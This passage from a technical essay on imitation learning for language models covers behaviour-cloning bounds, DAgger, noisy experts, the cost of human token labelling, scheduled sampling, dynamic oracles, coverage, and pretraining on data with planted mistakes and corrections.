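Sinha and colleagues showed this escape only for errors planted in the answers to *earlier turns*. In the pencil problem, the false 398 is in the solution the model is still writing, and it stays there. Their tests of long single turns offer only indirect evidence on this case. GPT-5, the best thinking model they tried, could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without any correction along the way, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. The final score doesn't show whether the model made that few errors or repaired some of them.

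Outside this artificial task, the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures of language-model agents, which act over many steps to complete a task, for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are their own judgements of other people's annotations, and an agent may repeat a mistake for reasons other than distribution shift. They also present the results as observations about 2025 models and expect that training on the specific task could change them.

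### Why copying whole texts can be enough

The theory has moved as much as the measurements. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved that behaviour cloning with the log-loss need not require more recordings for longer tasks. Suppose the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and trains on $n$ complete recordings. Let $R$ be the largest total reward one episode can give. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, then with probability $1-\delta$

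$$\text{lost reward} \;\lesssim\; R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". This is the form in which Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. The logarithm measures how much the learner has to find out in order to single out one policy. For an expert who varies, the fraction sits under a square root, so halving the loss takes four times as many recordings. The horizon $T$ appears in neither version.

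The older bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ is still correct. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the text is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that mistake can add a penalty of at most $R$, so the expected penalty is at most $RT\varepsilon$. When every step can add a penalty of 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$.

In the pencil problem, $R$ is 1 however long the solution is, because the final answer is either right or wrong. That removes one factor of $T$. The log-loss removes the other, because a model that minimises the log-loss summed over all tokens fits the distribution of whole texts, and the quality of that fit depends on the number of texts. A text twice as long gives the learner twice as many chances to make a mistake, but also twice as many labels to learn from.

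The model from the earlier example errs on one step in a thousand. If its errors are independent, about 39% of its 500-step texts contain at least one. The model therefore fits poorly when judged on whole texts, and the theorem implies that more recordings will improve the fit.

The horizon $T$ can still matter through $\log|\Pi|$, which grows in proportion to $T$ if the learner has a separate policy for every step, as in forward training. Language models avoid this growth because they use the same parameters at every position.

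Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can do better in general, even if the expert answers questions about every state the learner reaches. Questions can still help in particular kinds of problem, but anyone arguing for them has to say what makes the problem special. Yet training on a model's own text often works better in practice than training on recordings, and researchers have looked for the explanation in the proof's assumptions.

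### When the learner cannot match the expert

The proof requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. There may be no such setting when a small model copies a large one, or when a robot copies a person who can see more than the robot's camera can. Some error then remains no matter how many recordings there are.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this situation by comparing the trained model with the best one available in its class. They show that with next-token objectives, the trained model's error can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows with the horizon. A long text can therefore magnify a small mismatch, and the guarantee for cloning no longer holds.

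This result is about an objective, and it does not establish that expert labels on the learner's states would solve the problem. It is consistent with the classification by Spencer and colleagues, where cloning becomes risky once the learner can't represent the expert's policy. It is also consistent with real systems, where on-policy training often has an advantage when the student is small and the teacher is large.

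But that can't be the whole explanation. Sriraman and colleagues point out that on-policy training also helps when the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly.

### When the expert makes slips

Sriraman and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the recordings show the behaviour the learner should end up with. In their model, a clean expert $\pi^\star$ would do well, but the learner only has access to a noisy version of it:

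$$\pi^\star_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star + \eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the clean expert acts with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise the action comes from a noise distribution $\nu$. The noise could represent a writer's typing errors or a teacher model's occasional bad tokens. The learner aims to match the clean expert, even on long tasks where the noisy expert usually fails.

For recordings alone, they prove that the number required to reach a given accuracy rises by a factor of at most

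$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$$

again up to a constant. The number $\kappa$ limits how far the noise can favour the same actions as the policies under comparison, and it equals 1 if those policies are deterministic. With 1% noise and 500 steps, the factor is $1.01 \times 0.99^{-502}$, or about 157.

For example, suppose a correct solution is a chain of 500 steps, and a noisy expert has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never returns to the chain after a slip. The learner has narrowed its options to two policies that differ only in the last step. It can tell them apart from a recording only if all 500 steps are free of noise, which has a probability of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. It therefore needs 152 recordings on average, compared with one from a noise-free expert. If the learner can ask the expert questions instead, it can follow the chain to the last step by itself and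 ask there, and the expert gives a useful answer 99 times in 100.

The factor of roughly 150 therefore does occur in some tasks, but the general theorem gives it only as an upper limit. Sriraman and colleagues also prove a lower limit, $\eta\kappa(1-\eta)^{-(T+1)}$, which is about 1.5 for the same noise rate and number of steps with $\kappa = 1$. Both limits are large only for longer sequences. At 2,000 steps and the same noise rate, the upper limit is about 550 million and the lower about 5 million. With 0.1% noise and 500 steps, even the upper limit is only about 1.7. Large harm becomes possible when the noise rate exceeds about one divided by the number of steps.

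Asking the expert online avoids the exponential growth because the noise affects only the labels, not the learner's own path, so a bad label at step 60 doesn't spoil the state at step 61. One algorithm needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the horizon, provided the clean expert is deterministic, the noise is spread thinly over many possible actions, and the noise rate is not too high. Noise of 1% spread evenly over 10,000 possible tokens raises the bound on that number by only about 2%. The algorithm doesn't need the noise rate as an input.

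Their guarantee for experts who vary is much weaker. Its bound grows with the square of the horizon, and at 1% noise and 500 steps it is no better than the corresponding bound for recordings. For these experts, asking the expert shows an advantage only when texts are longer or noisier.

They also tested the idea on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its working. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which every later token was also noise. Cloning learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million interactions. The standard form of on-policy distillation, which uses a teacher model's probabilities to train a student on the student's own text, also learned nothing. The new method reached perfect accuracy. Its main difference is that the student writes with greedy decoding, as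 it will in use, so its own random choices don't lead it into errors. With a clean expert, most of the methods worked and cloning was the fastest.

The test gave the expert no chance to recover from a mistake, which makes it about the worst case for learning from recordings. A person who types "teh" normally goes on to finish the sentence correctly, so a recording of this is still useful after the mistake and may even show how to continue after one.

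### When labels on the learner's states should help

If a model can represent the expert, the recordings are clean and more of them are affordable, the theory and the early measurements give little reason to collect expert labels on the model's own text, because more recordings should work just as well. The case for labels is stronger when the model keeps making mistakes that the expert doesn't make. Suppose a small model gets products like 17 × 24 wrong 2% of the time, however many solutions it is trained on. The person who writes the solutions gets these products right, so the recordings never show anyone catching a wrong one. If the model writes "398" instead of 408, an expert label at that point could show how to catch the mistake.

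Labels also become more valuable as texts get longer if the recordings contain slips from which the writer doesn't recover. With one such slip per 10,000 tokens on average, 96% of 400-token solutions have none, but with one per 100 tokens, fewer than 2% have none. Checking the recordings and discarding the bad ones is an alternative if enough good ones remain, but at the higher rate nearly all would be discarded.

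In either case, labels help only if the expert can still do something useful in the state the learner has reached. They add little where the model recovers by itself, as it seems to in ordinary prose, or where the answer is already finished. They matter most in calculations and multi-step tasks where a mistake persists but someone could still correct it. Results from the Qwen3 thinking models suggest that a model already trained on its own attempts through reinforcement learning may have less to gain, but this is uncertain because their earlier working is deleted.

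The method of Sinha and colleagues could help a developer decide. For the pencil problem, the developer would take many half-finished solutions that contain a wrong product, copy each one with the product corrected, and compare what the model writes next. If the model makes more new mistakes after the wrong product, the wrong product is damaging its later work, and labels in those states address that damage directly. If it reasons equally well from 398 and from 408, there is no such damage. Labels could then still teach it to go back and correct the 398, but so might anything else that improves its multiplication or checking.

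## Why human experts cannot label a text model's states one by one

If a wrong product damages the rest of a model's solution, DAgger's remedy is to show an expert the model's unfinished text and ask for the next token. As Foster and colleagues note, though, access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible, and most imitation learning still relies on recordings. The case against human labels for text rests on five claims, some much stronger than others: there are too many states, one token carries too little information, the right label after a mistake is unclear, labels go out of date, and the expert has to be better than the model.

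### The hours

The human expert took about 67 minutes to label the 20 laps of Super Tux Kart at five labels a second. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a training run for text in which the learner wrote four answers to each of about 77,000 prompts, and a stronger model acted as the expert and scored every token.

Suppose a person did that model's job. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and a label takes 5 seconds, the work comes to

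$$77{,}000 \times 4 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 \text{ seconds} \approx 428{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 214 years of work for one person. At 30 dollars an hour, it would cost about 12.8 million dollars.

The answer length and the labelling speed are both assumptions, and five seconds may be too fast. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), people compared two candidate tokens and judged which was more likely to come next. A set of 120 comparisons took roughly 30 minutes, or about 15 seconds each.

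| Tokens per answer | Seconds per label | Hours of expert work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2, the kart player's speed | 17,000 |
| 400, as in the pencil problem | 5 | 171,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 428,000 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.3 million |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4.3 million |

The calculation also assumes that a person would need to label as many answers as the teacher model scored. The number needed could be higher, because a person's label is a single token while the teacher gives probabilities. It could be much lower, because most tokens in an answer don't need an expert's attention. In an example from Thinking Machines, the teacher's heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning.

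An expert could therefore read each answer, find the place where it first goes wrong, and label only that state. At two minutes per answer, this takes about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work, which a large company could easily afford. So experts can still label some states, but there are too many for DAgger in its literal form, where the expert labels every state the learner visits.

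### What one token tells the learner

An expert model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, whereas a person names one token. In the pencil problem, a sentence that begins "Each class" could continue with "gets", "receives", "will" or "ends". A person who likes all four equally still has to pick one. If they pick "gets", training raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the other three. If the model being trained had written "receives", DAgger would also count a disagreement, although "receives" was not a mistake.

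People can't easily supply the missing probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and looked for an indirect way to recover a person's probability for one of them. If $h(x \mid c)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, then

$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

A person can at least try to estimate each ratio in the sum by answering a question about two tokens. But there are 50,000 ratios, so at 15 seconds each, a single state would take 208 hours. To measure a person's probabilities, Shlegeris and colleagues had to use a language model, a small version of GPT-2, to shorten the list to about ten likely tokens per passage.

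Even then, people estimated the relative odds of two tokens less accurately than that small GPT-2. The study's design may have understated their accuracy, because they had only 11 percentages to choose from and some found the scoring hard to understand.

People also did poorly when they only had to guess the most likely next token. In 18,530 guesses on web text, 60 participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Awkward tokens may explain part of the gap, because it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models also do better because they can store more general knowledge than people.

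This does not show that a person's labels are bad. The guessing game tests whether people can predict what a stranger wrote, whereas a DAgger expert only has to write a sensible next token of their own. Shlegeris and colleagues make the same distinction to explain how people can write better than GPT-2 but predict text less well. They note that coherent writing requires only one reasonable continuation.

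A single token is a valid sample from the expert's policy. If the expert labels many similar states, "gets" and "receives" will appear in roughly the proportions the expert would use, and a model trained with the log-loss will learn those proportions, as it does from recorded text. The drawback is that each label carries little information, so the expert has to supply more of them.

### What to write after a mistake

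Once the model has written "17 × 24 = 398", the expert has at least three options: continue from the false number and work towards 48, retract it with a "wait", or start the whole solution again. A competent writer might do any of these, so the labelling instructions have to specify one.

That choice affects recoverability, the $u$ in DAgger's guarantee. If the expert continues from 398, the answer is wrong and loses the full reward, whereas retracting 398 only adds a few tokens. The model and the problem are the same in both cases, so the instructions determine whether $u$ is large or small.

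Continuing the flawed reasoning is a plausible choice. In an example from Thinking Machines, the learner treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the start of that reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because the answer was predictable from the text before it.

A written rule such as "correct any mistake at the first opportunity" could settle the matter, and this one works well for arithmetic. But in DAgger's simplest version, the model doesn't act on the expert's labels during the rollout, so an expert who labels every state by this rule has to write "wait" again at nearly every one of the 340 states after 398. The dataset then holds hundreds of examples of writing "wait" and none of what to write after it. Those can only come in a later round, once the model has learned to write "wait" by itself.

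People find this kind of advice hard to give even for robots. In an experiment in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), participants taught a robot to separate an object from others, once by steering the robot and once by labelling its movements afterwards, without seeing what their corrections would have done. The analysis suggested that they had difficulty with the labelling. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) also describes real-time corrections for DAgger as potentially impractical for people.

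The rule is harder to apply outside arithmetic. If the second paragraph of an essay is dull or makes a debatable claim, one expert will retract it and another will carry on. A model trained on both experts' labels learns a mixture of the two habits, so it will sometimes retract a good paragraph. Better instructions for the experts can reduce this problem, but somebody has to write them for every kind of text the model produces.

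### Labels for a model that keeps changing

The labels are strictly on-policy only while the model that wrote the text stays the same. Thinking Machines' run had about 150 training steps, and the model produced roughly 2,000 new answers per step. Again assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and 5 seconds per token, labelling one step would take about 2,850 hours. About 360 people working eight-hour days could label one step per day, so the full run would take them 150 working days.

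However, experts may not need to label new prefixes every time the model changes. A good label for a prefix stays correct after the model changes, though the prefix becomes less likely to come up. DAgger keeps its old labels, and five rounds were nearly enough for the kart. Experts could therefore label a few large batches, with training in between.

It is uncertain how much worse training would be if the expert labelled answers in only a few batches. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, examined the extreme case of a single batch, with a teacher model as the expert. They computed the teacher's probabilities once, on answers collected in advance, and reused them throughout training. This simple version did not reliably match training in which the teacher scored new answers as it went on. The result suggests that labelling only once is risky, but it does not show how well five or ten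 batches would work.

### An expert who is better than the model

A learner trained with DAgger can't exceed the expert's level except by accident, so a human expert has to know something the model doesn't. People easily met this requirement when the learner was driving a kart that kept falling off the track. But the learner in Thinking Machines' run already solved 60% of the competition mathematics problems in AIME'24 before the teacher scored anything. A person labelling its solutions would have to find the errors in the other 40%.

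Fewer people can do this than can play a racing game, and they charge more. Shlegeris and colleagues paid 30 dollars an hour for guesses about ordinary web text, a task that required no special training. If a mathematician charged 100 dollars an hour, the 428,000 hours would cost about 43 million dollars.

But the expert only needs to be better than the model in the states they label, and they can have help. Anyone with the worked solution to the pencil problem can see that 398 should be 408, even if they couldn't have solved the problem alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one for language models too.

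Doubt about experts' competence is therefore a weak objection to expert labelling when somebody already has the right answer, but a stronger one when nobody does, as with a new proof or a difficult diagnosis. It also becomes stronger as models improve, while the other difficulties stay much the same.

### Larger actions

Much of the difficulty comes from asking experts for one token at a time. People normally write sentences and whole answers, so an obvious solution is to treat a whole sentence or answer as a single action.

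Suppose an action is a complete answer to a single prompt. The task is then a contextual bandit with a horizon of 1, and the only state is the prompt. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, the distribution of first states is the same for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, because no earlier action could have affected it:

$$d_\pi^1 = d_{\pi'}^1$$

When DAgger is applied to the pencil problem, the model reads the prompt and writes its solution with the false 398. The expert then labels the state the model visited, which is the prompt alone, so the label is a correct solution written from scratch. DAgger never uses the model's solution, because it isn't part of any state. Whether the expert's action or the model's takes effect makes no difference, because the episode ends either way. Twenty rounds of DAgger therefore produce the same kind of data as one batch of demonstrations 20 times the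 size of one round.

DAgger has become behaviour cloning on demonstrations. Its rounds could still help a developer choose prompts, by looking at the model's failures and asking for demonstrations on similar prompts, but those demonstrations don't label the model's own mistakes. An expert who edits the model's answer stays closer to those mistakes, but the edit replaces the mistaken 398 with 408, so the model still gets no example of how to continue after 398.

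The two classical bounds no longer differ much, since $T^2\varepsilon$ and $uT\varepsilon$ become $\varepsilon$ and $u\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ is now the chance that something in the whole answer is wrong, which is much larger than the chance of one wrong token that it measured before. The distribution shift within the answer also remains, because the model still learns each token from the expert's prefixes.

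An action could also be a line, with the expert reading the model's solution so far and writing the next one. This is a more natural request than asking for a token, but a line takes longer to write. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 lines and each takes 30 seconds, labelling Thinking Machines' run would still take about 128,000 hours, 70% less than labelling every token. Only the first token of each line would label a state that the model had reached entirely by itself.

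Treating a whole reply as one action suits DAgger better when a task has several turns, because the model's earlier replies are then part of the next state. With a single prompt, a developer has to choose between asking experts for labels partway through the answer, which people find hard to give, and asking them to write whole answers, which are ordinary demonstrations.

### Using the reference text as the expert

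Researchers have also tried to get labels without a human expert. Many training sets pair each input with a correct output, such as a translation or a caption, called the *reference*. If the reference could serve as the expert, labelling would need no further human work.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. *Scheduled sampling* goes through a reference one token at a time and flips a weighted coin at each position:

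1. With probability $p$, the model receives the reference token as its next input.
2. Otherwise, it receives a token of its own.
3. In both cases, the training target is the next token of the reference.

At first $p$ is 1, which is plain teacher forcing. It falls during training, so the model increasingly works from its own text. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captioning, with 75,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing, and used BLEU to score the results against the reference captions.

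| Training input | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Reference tokens only | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
| Random words in place of the model's own | 29.2 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 |

The system came first in a 2015 captioning competition. The random words gave almost a quarter of the improvement even though they have nothing to do with the model's actual mistakes, so some of the benefit came from noise in general.

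The weakness is in step 3, where the reference token may make no sense after the model's own words. Scheduled sampling produces both the doubled "walk" in the example from Ranzato and colleagues and the false equation in the pencil problem.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this flaw affects the objective itself. His proof uses texts of just two symbols. Let $P$ be their true distribution and $Q$ the model. When the coin selects the model's own first symbol, the second symbol still comes from a recorded text, whose first symbol the model doesn't get to see. In those cases, the first symbol in the input says nothing about the target, so the best the model can do is to predict how common each second symbol is overall. If the model has learned the right frequencies for the first symbol, the best prediction for the second is

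$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = p\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-p)\,P(x_2)$$

Suppose half of all texts are "aa" and half are "bb". After "a", the model should predict "a" with probability 1, and it learns to do so under teacher forcing. Scheduled sampling gives the model the true first symbol with probability $p$ and a symbol sampled from the model otherwise. With $p = 0.5$, the model learns to predict "a" after "a" with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. When $p$ reaches zero, this probability is 0.5, and the model has learned to ignore the first symbol.

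Statisticians call such an objective *inconsistent*, because optimising it doesn't yield the true distribution, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which symbols are common at each position, regardless of what came before. Such a model recovers from its mistakes only because its predictions don't depend on them.

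Huszár speculates that the captioning results improved partly by luck, and because training stopped before the objective could harm the model fully. Captioning may also be an easier test, since the model can still use the picture when it neglects its own earlier words.

### Computing the best next token

Scheduled sampling would have a sound target if the target depended on the model's own prefix. A *dynamic oracle* computes such a target by finding the completion of the prefix that would score best against the reference, then using the first token of that completion as the label. The idea comes from programs that parse sentences.

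Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, built an exact oracle for *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The algorithm compares the model's text so far with every opening of the reference and keeps the openings that are the fewest edits away. No completion can have a smaller edit distance from the reference than that minimum, and copying the rest of the reference after any of those openings achieves it. The best next tokens are therefore the ones that follow those openings in the reference.

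In one example, the reference is "SUNDAY" and the model writes "SATRAPY". After the model has written "SA", the best next letter is U or N, because "SA" is one edit away from both "S" and "SU", the first letters of the reference. Finishing the word with the rest of the reference then gives "SAUNDAY" or "SANDAY", each one edit from "SUNDAY".

| The model's text so far | Fewest edits in the finished word | Best next letters |
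|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | U |
| SA | 1 | U, N |
| SAT | 2 | U, N, D |
| SATR | 3 | U, N, D, A |
| SATRA | 3 | Y |

The model then trains on its own text, with a target that gives equal probability to each of the best letters. This very nearly meets DAgger's requirements. The labels cover every state, include all the acceptable actions, and take so little computation that they can always be kept up to date. In speech recognition, the method's word error rate was 9.3% on recordings of Wall Street Journal articles and 4.5% on the easier part of Librispeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Both were the best results for that kind of system at the time.

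An edit-distance oracle suits speech recognition because a recording has one correct transcript and edit distance fairly measures how far another transcript is from it. For freer text, the faults of edit distance become faults in the oracle's labels. With whole words as the units and "I took a long walk" as the reference, the oracle rates "long", "walk" and the end of the sentence as equally good continuations of "I took a walk". It again allows the doubled "walk" because "I took a walk walk" is only one substitution away from the reference. In the pencil problem, it rates 250 as the best token after "398 − 158 =" because the resulting false equation differs from the correct one in only one place.

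*Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2024) combined DAgger with oracles for other measures. An exact oracle is possible when the score is a sum of contributions, one for each token given the text before it. This is true of one of the paper's tasks, finding names in a text, where the model tags each word as the beginning of a name, the inside of a name or neither. If the model has started a place name one word too early, the reference tag for the next word is still "beginning", which would split the name in two, so the oracle gives "inside" instead.

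The usual scores for summaries and translations have no such structure, because they depend on word counts over the whole text. Finding the best completion exactly would take too long, so Yang and colleagues used an approximate search that keeps a few promising continuations. They compared three ways of training:

| Task and score | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | DAgger with a dynamic oracle |
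|---|---|---|---|
| Names in online posts, partial-match F1 | 47.52 | 48.91 | 49.40 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 19.59 | 20.02 | 20.79 at best |
| Slovenian to English, BLEU | 11.28 | 11.25 | 11.44 at best |

The gains on names and summaries are small but in the same direction. For summaries, the difference between DAgger and scheduled sampling had a p-value of 0.055. Yang and colleagues describe this as significant, although it is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

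Translation showed no real benefit. The model had scored 11.67 before this stage, so all three methods made it slightly worse. Yang and colleagues had trained it for 167 passes through the data before bringing in the oracle, and they think this was too late. In a separate check, the oracle's completions beat the reference's by 2.98 BLEU points after two passes, but by only 0.11 after 21. By then the model's prefixes were so close to the reference that copying the reference worked almost as well. They also note that DAgger helped pretrained models but failed with the translation model, which was trained from scratch.

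These scores can rise only slightly when any reader would see a bigger improvement. In one of their examples, the reference is "so we should submit the conference paper by midnight", and the model has left out "the". Scheduled sampling would train it to write "by by midnight", but the oracle removes the repetition. The BLEU score rises from 36.9 to 37.7.

These oracles depend on distance from a single reference, which is a poor measure of quality for open-ended text because a request for advice or an essay has countless good answers. The approximate search also takes its words only from the reference. A reference solution to the pencil problem contains no mistake and therefore no "wait", so the search could never produce a retraction. A different score could check only whether the final answer is 50, which would reward retracting the 398. But an oracle for that score would have to find a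 continuation from the model's faulty text to the right answer, which requires solving the problem as the expert would.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Large Language Models* uses the reference differently, by having the same language model act as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also sees a worked solution, and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's attempt. The hypothesis is that a model can explain a correct answer more easily than it can find one. The reference no longer has to contain the right token for every faulty prefix, because a teacher that has read "408" in the solution may recognise 398 as a mistake and work out what should come next.

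## What pretraining on text supplies in place of expert labels

Before anyone writes demonstrations for a language model, it has trained on a huge body of existing text, its *corpus*. This training partly replaces expert labels in two ways. The model makes fewer mistakes per token, and text that contains mistakes is less unfamiliar to it, because people publish faulty code, flawed arguments and corrections as well as polished prose.

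### Which part of the bound changes

The bound for behaviour cloning is $T^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a wrong action in a state the expert would visit. Pretraining lowers $\varepsilon$. It also weakens the assumption behind one of the two factors of $T$, that a learner errs at every step after its first mistake, because a model trained on many flawed texts may continue sensibly after a mistake.

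Suppose a model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per token until its first mistake, and with probability $q$ per token afterwards. The expected number of mistakes in $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{T} (1-\varepsilon)^{h-1}\,\varepsilon\,\big[1+(T-h)\,q\big]$$

For a solution of 400 tokens, this gives:

| Error rate before the first mistake | Error rate after it | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
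| 0.001 | 1 | 70.5 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 37.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly halves the number of mistakes, but lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.01 removes nearly all of them. Both changes lower the $\varepsilon$ in DAgger's bound, $uT\varepsilon$, because that $\varepsilon$ is measured on the learner's own states. Neither changes $u$, which depends on the task and on how well the expert can repair a mistake.

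How far pretraining lowers $q$ depends on what follows mistakes in the corpus. Corpora contain plenty of mistakes, but the corrections seldom appear next to them. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) notes that faulty code and its later fix often coexist in a program's revision history, so a model may learn the faulty version. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a prose writer who notices an error deletes it before publishing.

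Pretrained models nevertheless learn to correct some errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested OLMo-2 models saved at different points in pretraining on reasoning with planted errors. The models showed at least some ability to correct themselves in about 64% of task attempts, and they pointed out errors more often with more pretraining. Pretrained models rarely correct themselves when no error has been planted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

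### Coverage

A pretrained model has *coverage* of a task if it gives good answers a non-negligible probability, even if it usually writes something else. A developer can sample hundreds of answers from such a model, pick out the good ones and train the model to produce more like them. A behaviour that appears in 0.6% of answers can therefore be useful to a developer, even though it is of little use to someone who asks once.

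Later training needs coverage because it mostly works with what the model already produces. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 16 attempts will all fail 98.4% of the time, leaving reinforcement learning with no success to reward.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise. Let $\pi$ be the distribution the training texts come from, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a whole answer. The *coverage profile* is

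$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It is the share of answers, drawn from $\pi$, to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. Despite the name, a low value is good.

Suppose writers solve the pencil problem in four ways, each with probability 0.25, and the model has learned them unequally:

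| Solution | Probability among writers | Probability under the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.001 | 250 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | infinite |

At $N = 10$, the model fails to cover C and D, so the coverage profile is 0.5. At $N = 1{,}000$, only D remains uncovered, so the profile falls to 0.25. The expected log-loss is infinite because of D alone, even though the model will often solve the problem.

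The number $N$ corresponds to a budget of attempts in *Best-of-N* sampling, where a model writes $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues show that the reward lost relative to a policy that is good at the task is of the same order as the coverage profile measured against that policy. The training texts need not be reliable. If 10% of them are correct, considering only those multiplies their probabilities by ten. A model with a profile of 0.01 at $N = 100$ against all the texts therefore has a profile of at most 0.1 at $N = 1{,}000$ against the correct ones.

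The log-loss seems at first to guarantee very little coverage for long texts. Suppose the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's is 0.01 per token, which adds up to 0.4 over 40 tokens and 4 over 400. By a standard inequality, roughly $e^{0.4/0.1} \approx 55$ attempts are enough to bring the loss down to 0.1 for the short text, and roughly $e^{4/0.1} \approx 2 \times 10^{17}$ for the long one.

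The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows why this is too pessimistic. Suppose the learner picks the policy with the lowest log-loss on $n$ texts from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the true one. Let $M_N$ be the number of policies left in $\Pi$ after merging those whose log-probabilities never differ by more than a constant times $\log N$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n \log N} + \frac{\log M_N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

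The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text, and its first term shrinks as the budget of attempts grows. This is because every training text to which a policy gives less than $1/N$ of its true probability adds at least $\log N$ to that policy's log-loss, relative to the true policy's. A policy that fails on many texts therefore can't have the lowest loss. The proof uses only this one-sided argument, so it doesn't have to account for the small errors that add up along a text.

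As in the theorem of Foster and colleagues, length can still matter through the size of $\Pi$. For one rich class of simplified language models, Chen and colleagues replace length with a measure of how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text, which is a small share in most writing. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task with three text lengths. The total error grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile ended up about the same for all three. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while the log-ratio error was still falling, so the version with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for later training.

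The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, though rescaling the gradients removes it. They also assume that prompts in later training resemble those in pretraining, and they do not establish exactly how much coverage reinforcement learning needs. More basically, the corpus has to contain the good answers. If hardly anyone in it writes "wait, that product is wrong" in the middle of a solution, a model can learn the corpus perfectly and still almost never write it.

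### Putting mistakes and corrections into the corpus

A developer could add such passages. In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested this on small models that they pretrained entirely on artificial school mathematics. A program generated the problems and solutions, and all arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy. The hard part was working out the order of the steps. The typical mistake was to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on, as a solution to the pencil problem would if it began with the number of pencils per class.

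The program could therefore produce mistakes as easily as correct steps. Before each correct step, it inserted a false start with a fixed probability. A false start was the opening of a step that was not yet possible, followed by a marker that retracted it. After each false start, another could follow with the same probability. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and false starts used some of them, so training data with false starts contained fewer problems.

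The training problems needed at most 15 operations in the easier set and 21 in the harder one. The test problems went up to 23 and 32:

| Probability of a false start | Accuracy at 23 operations | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

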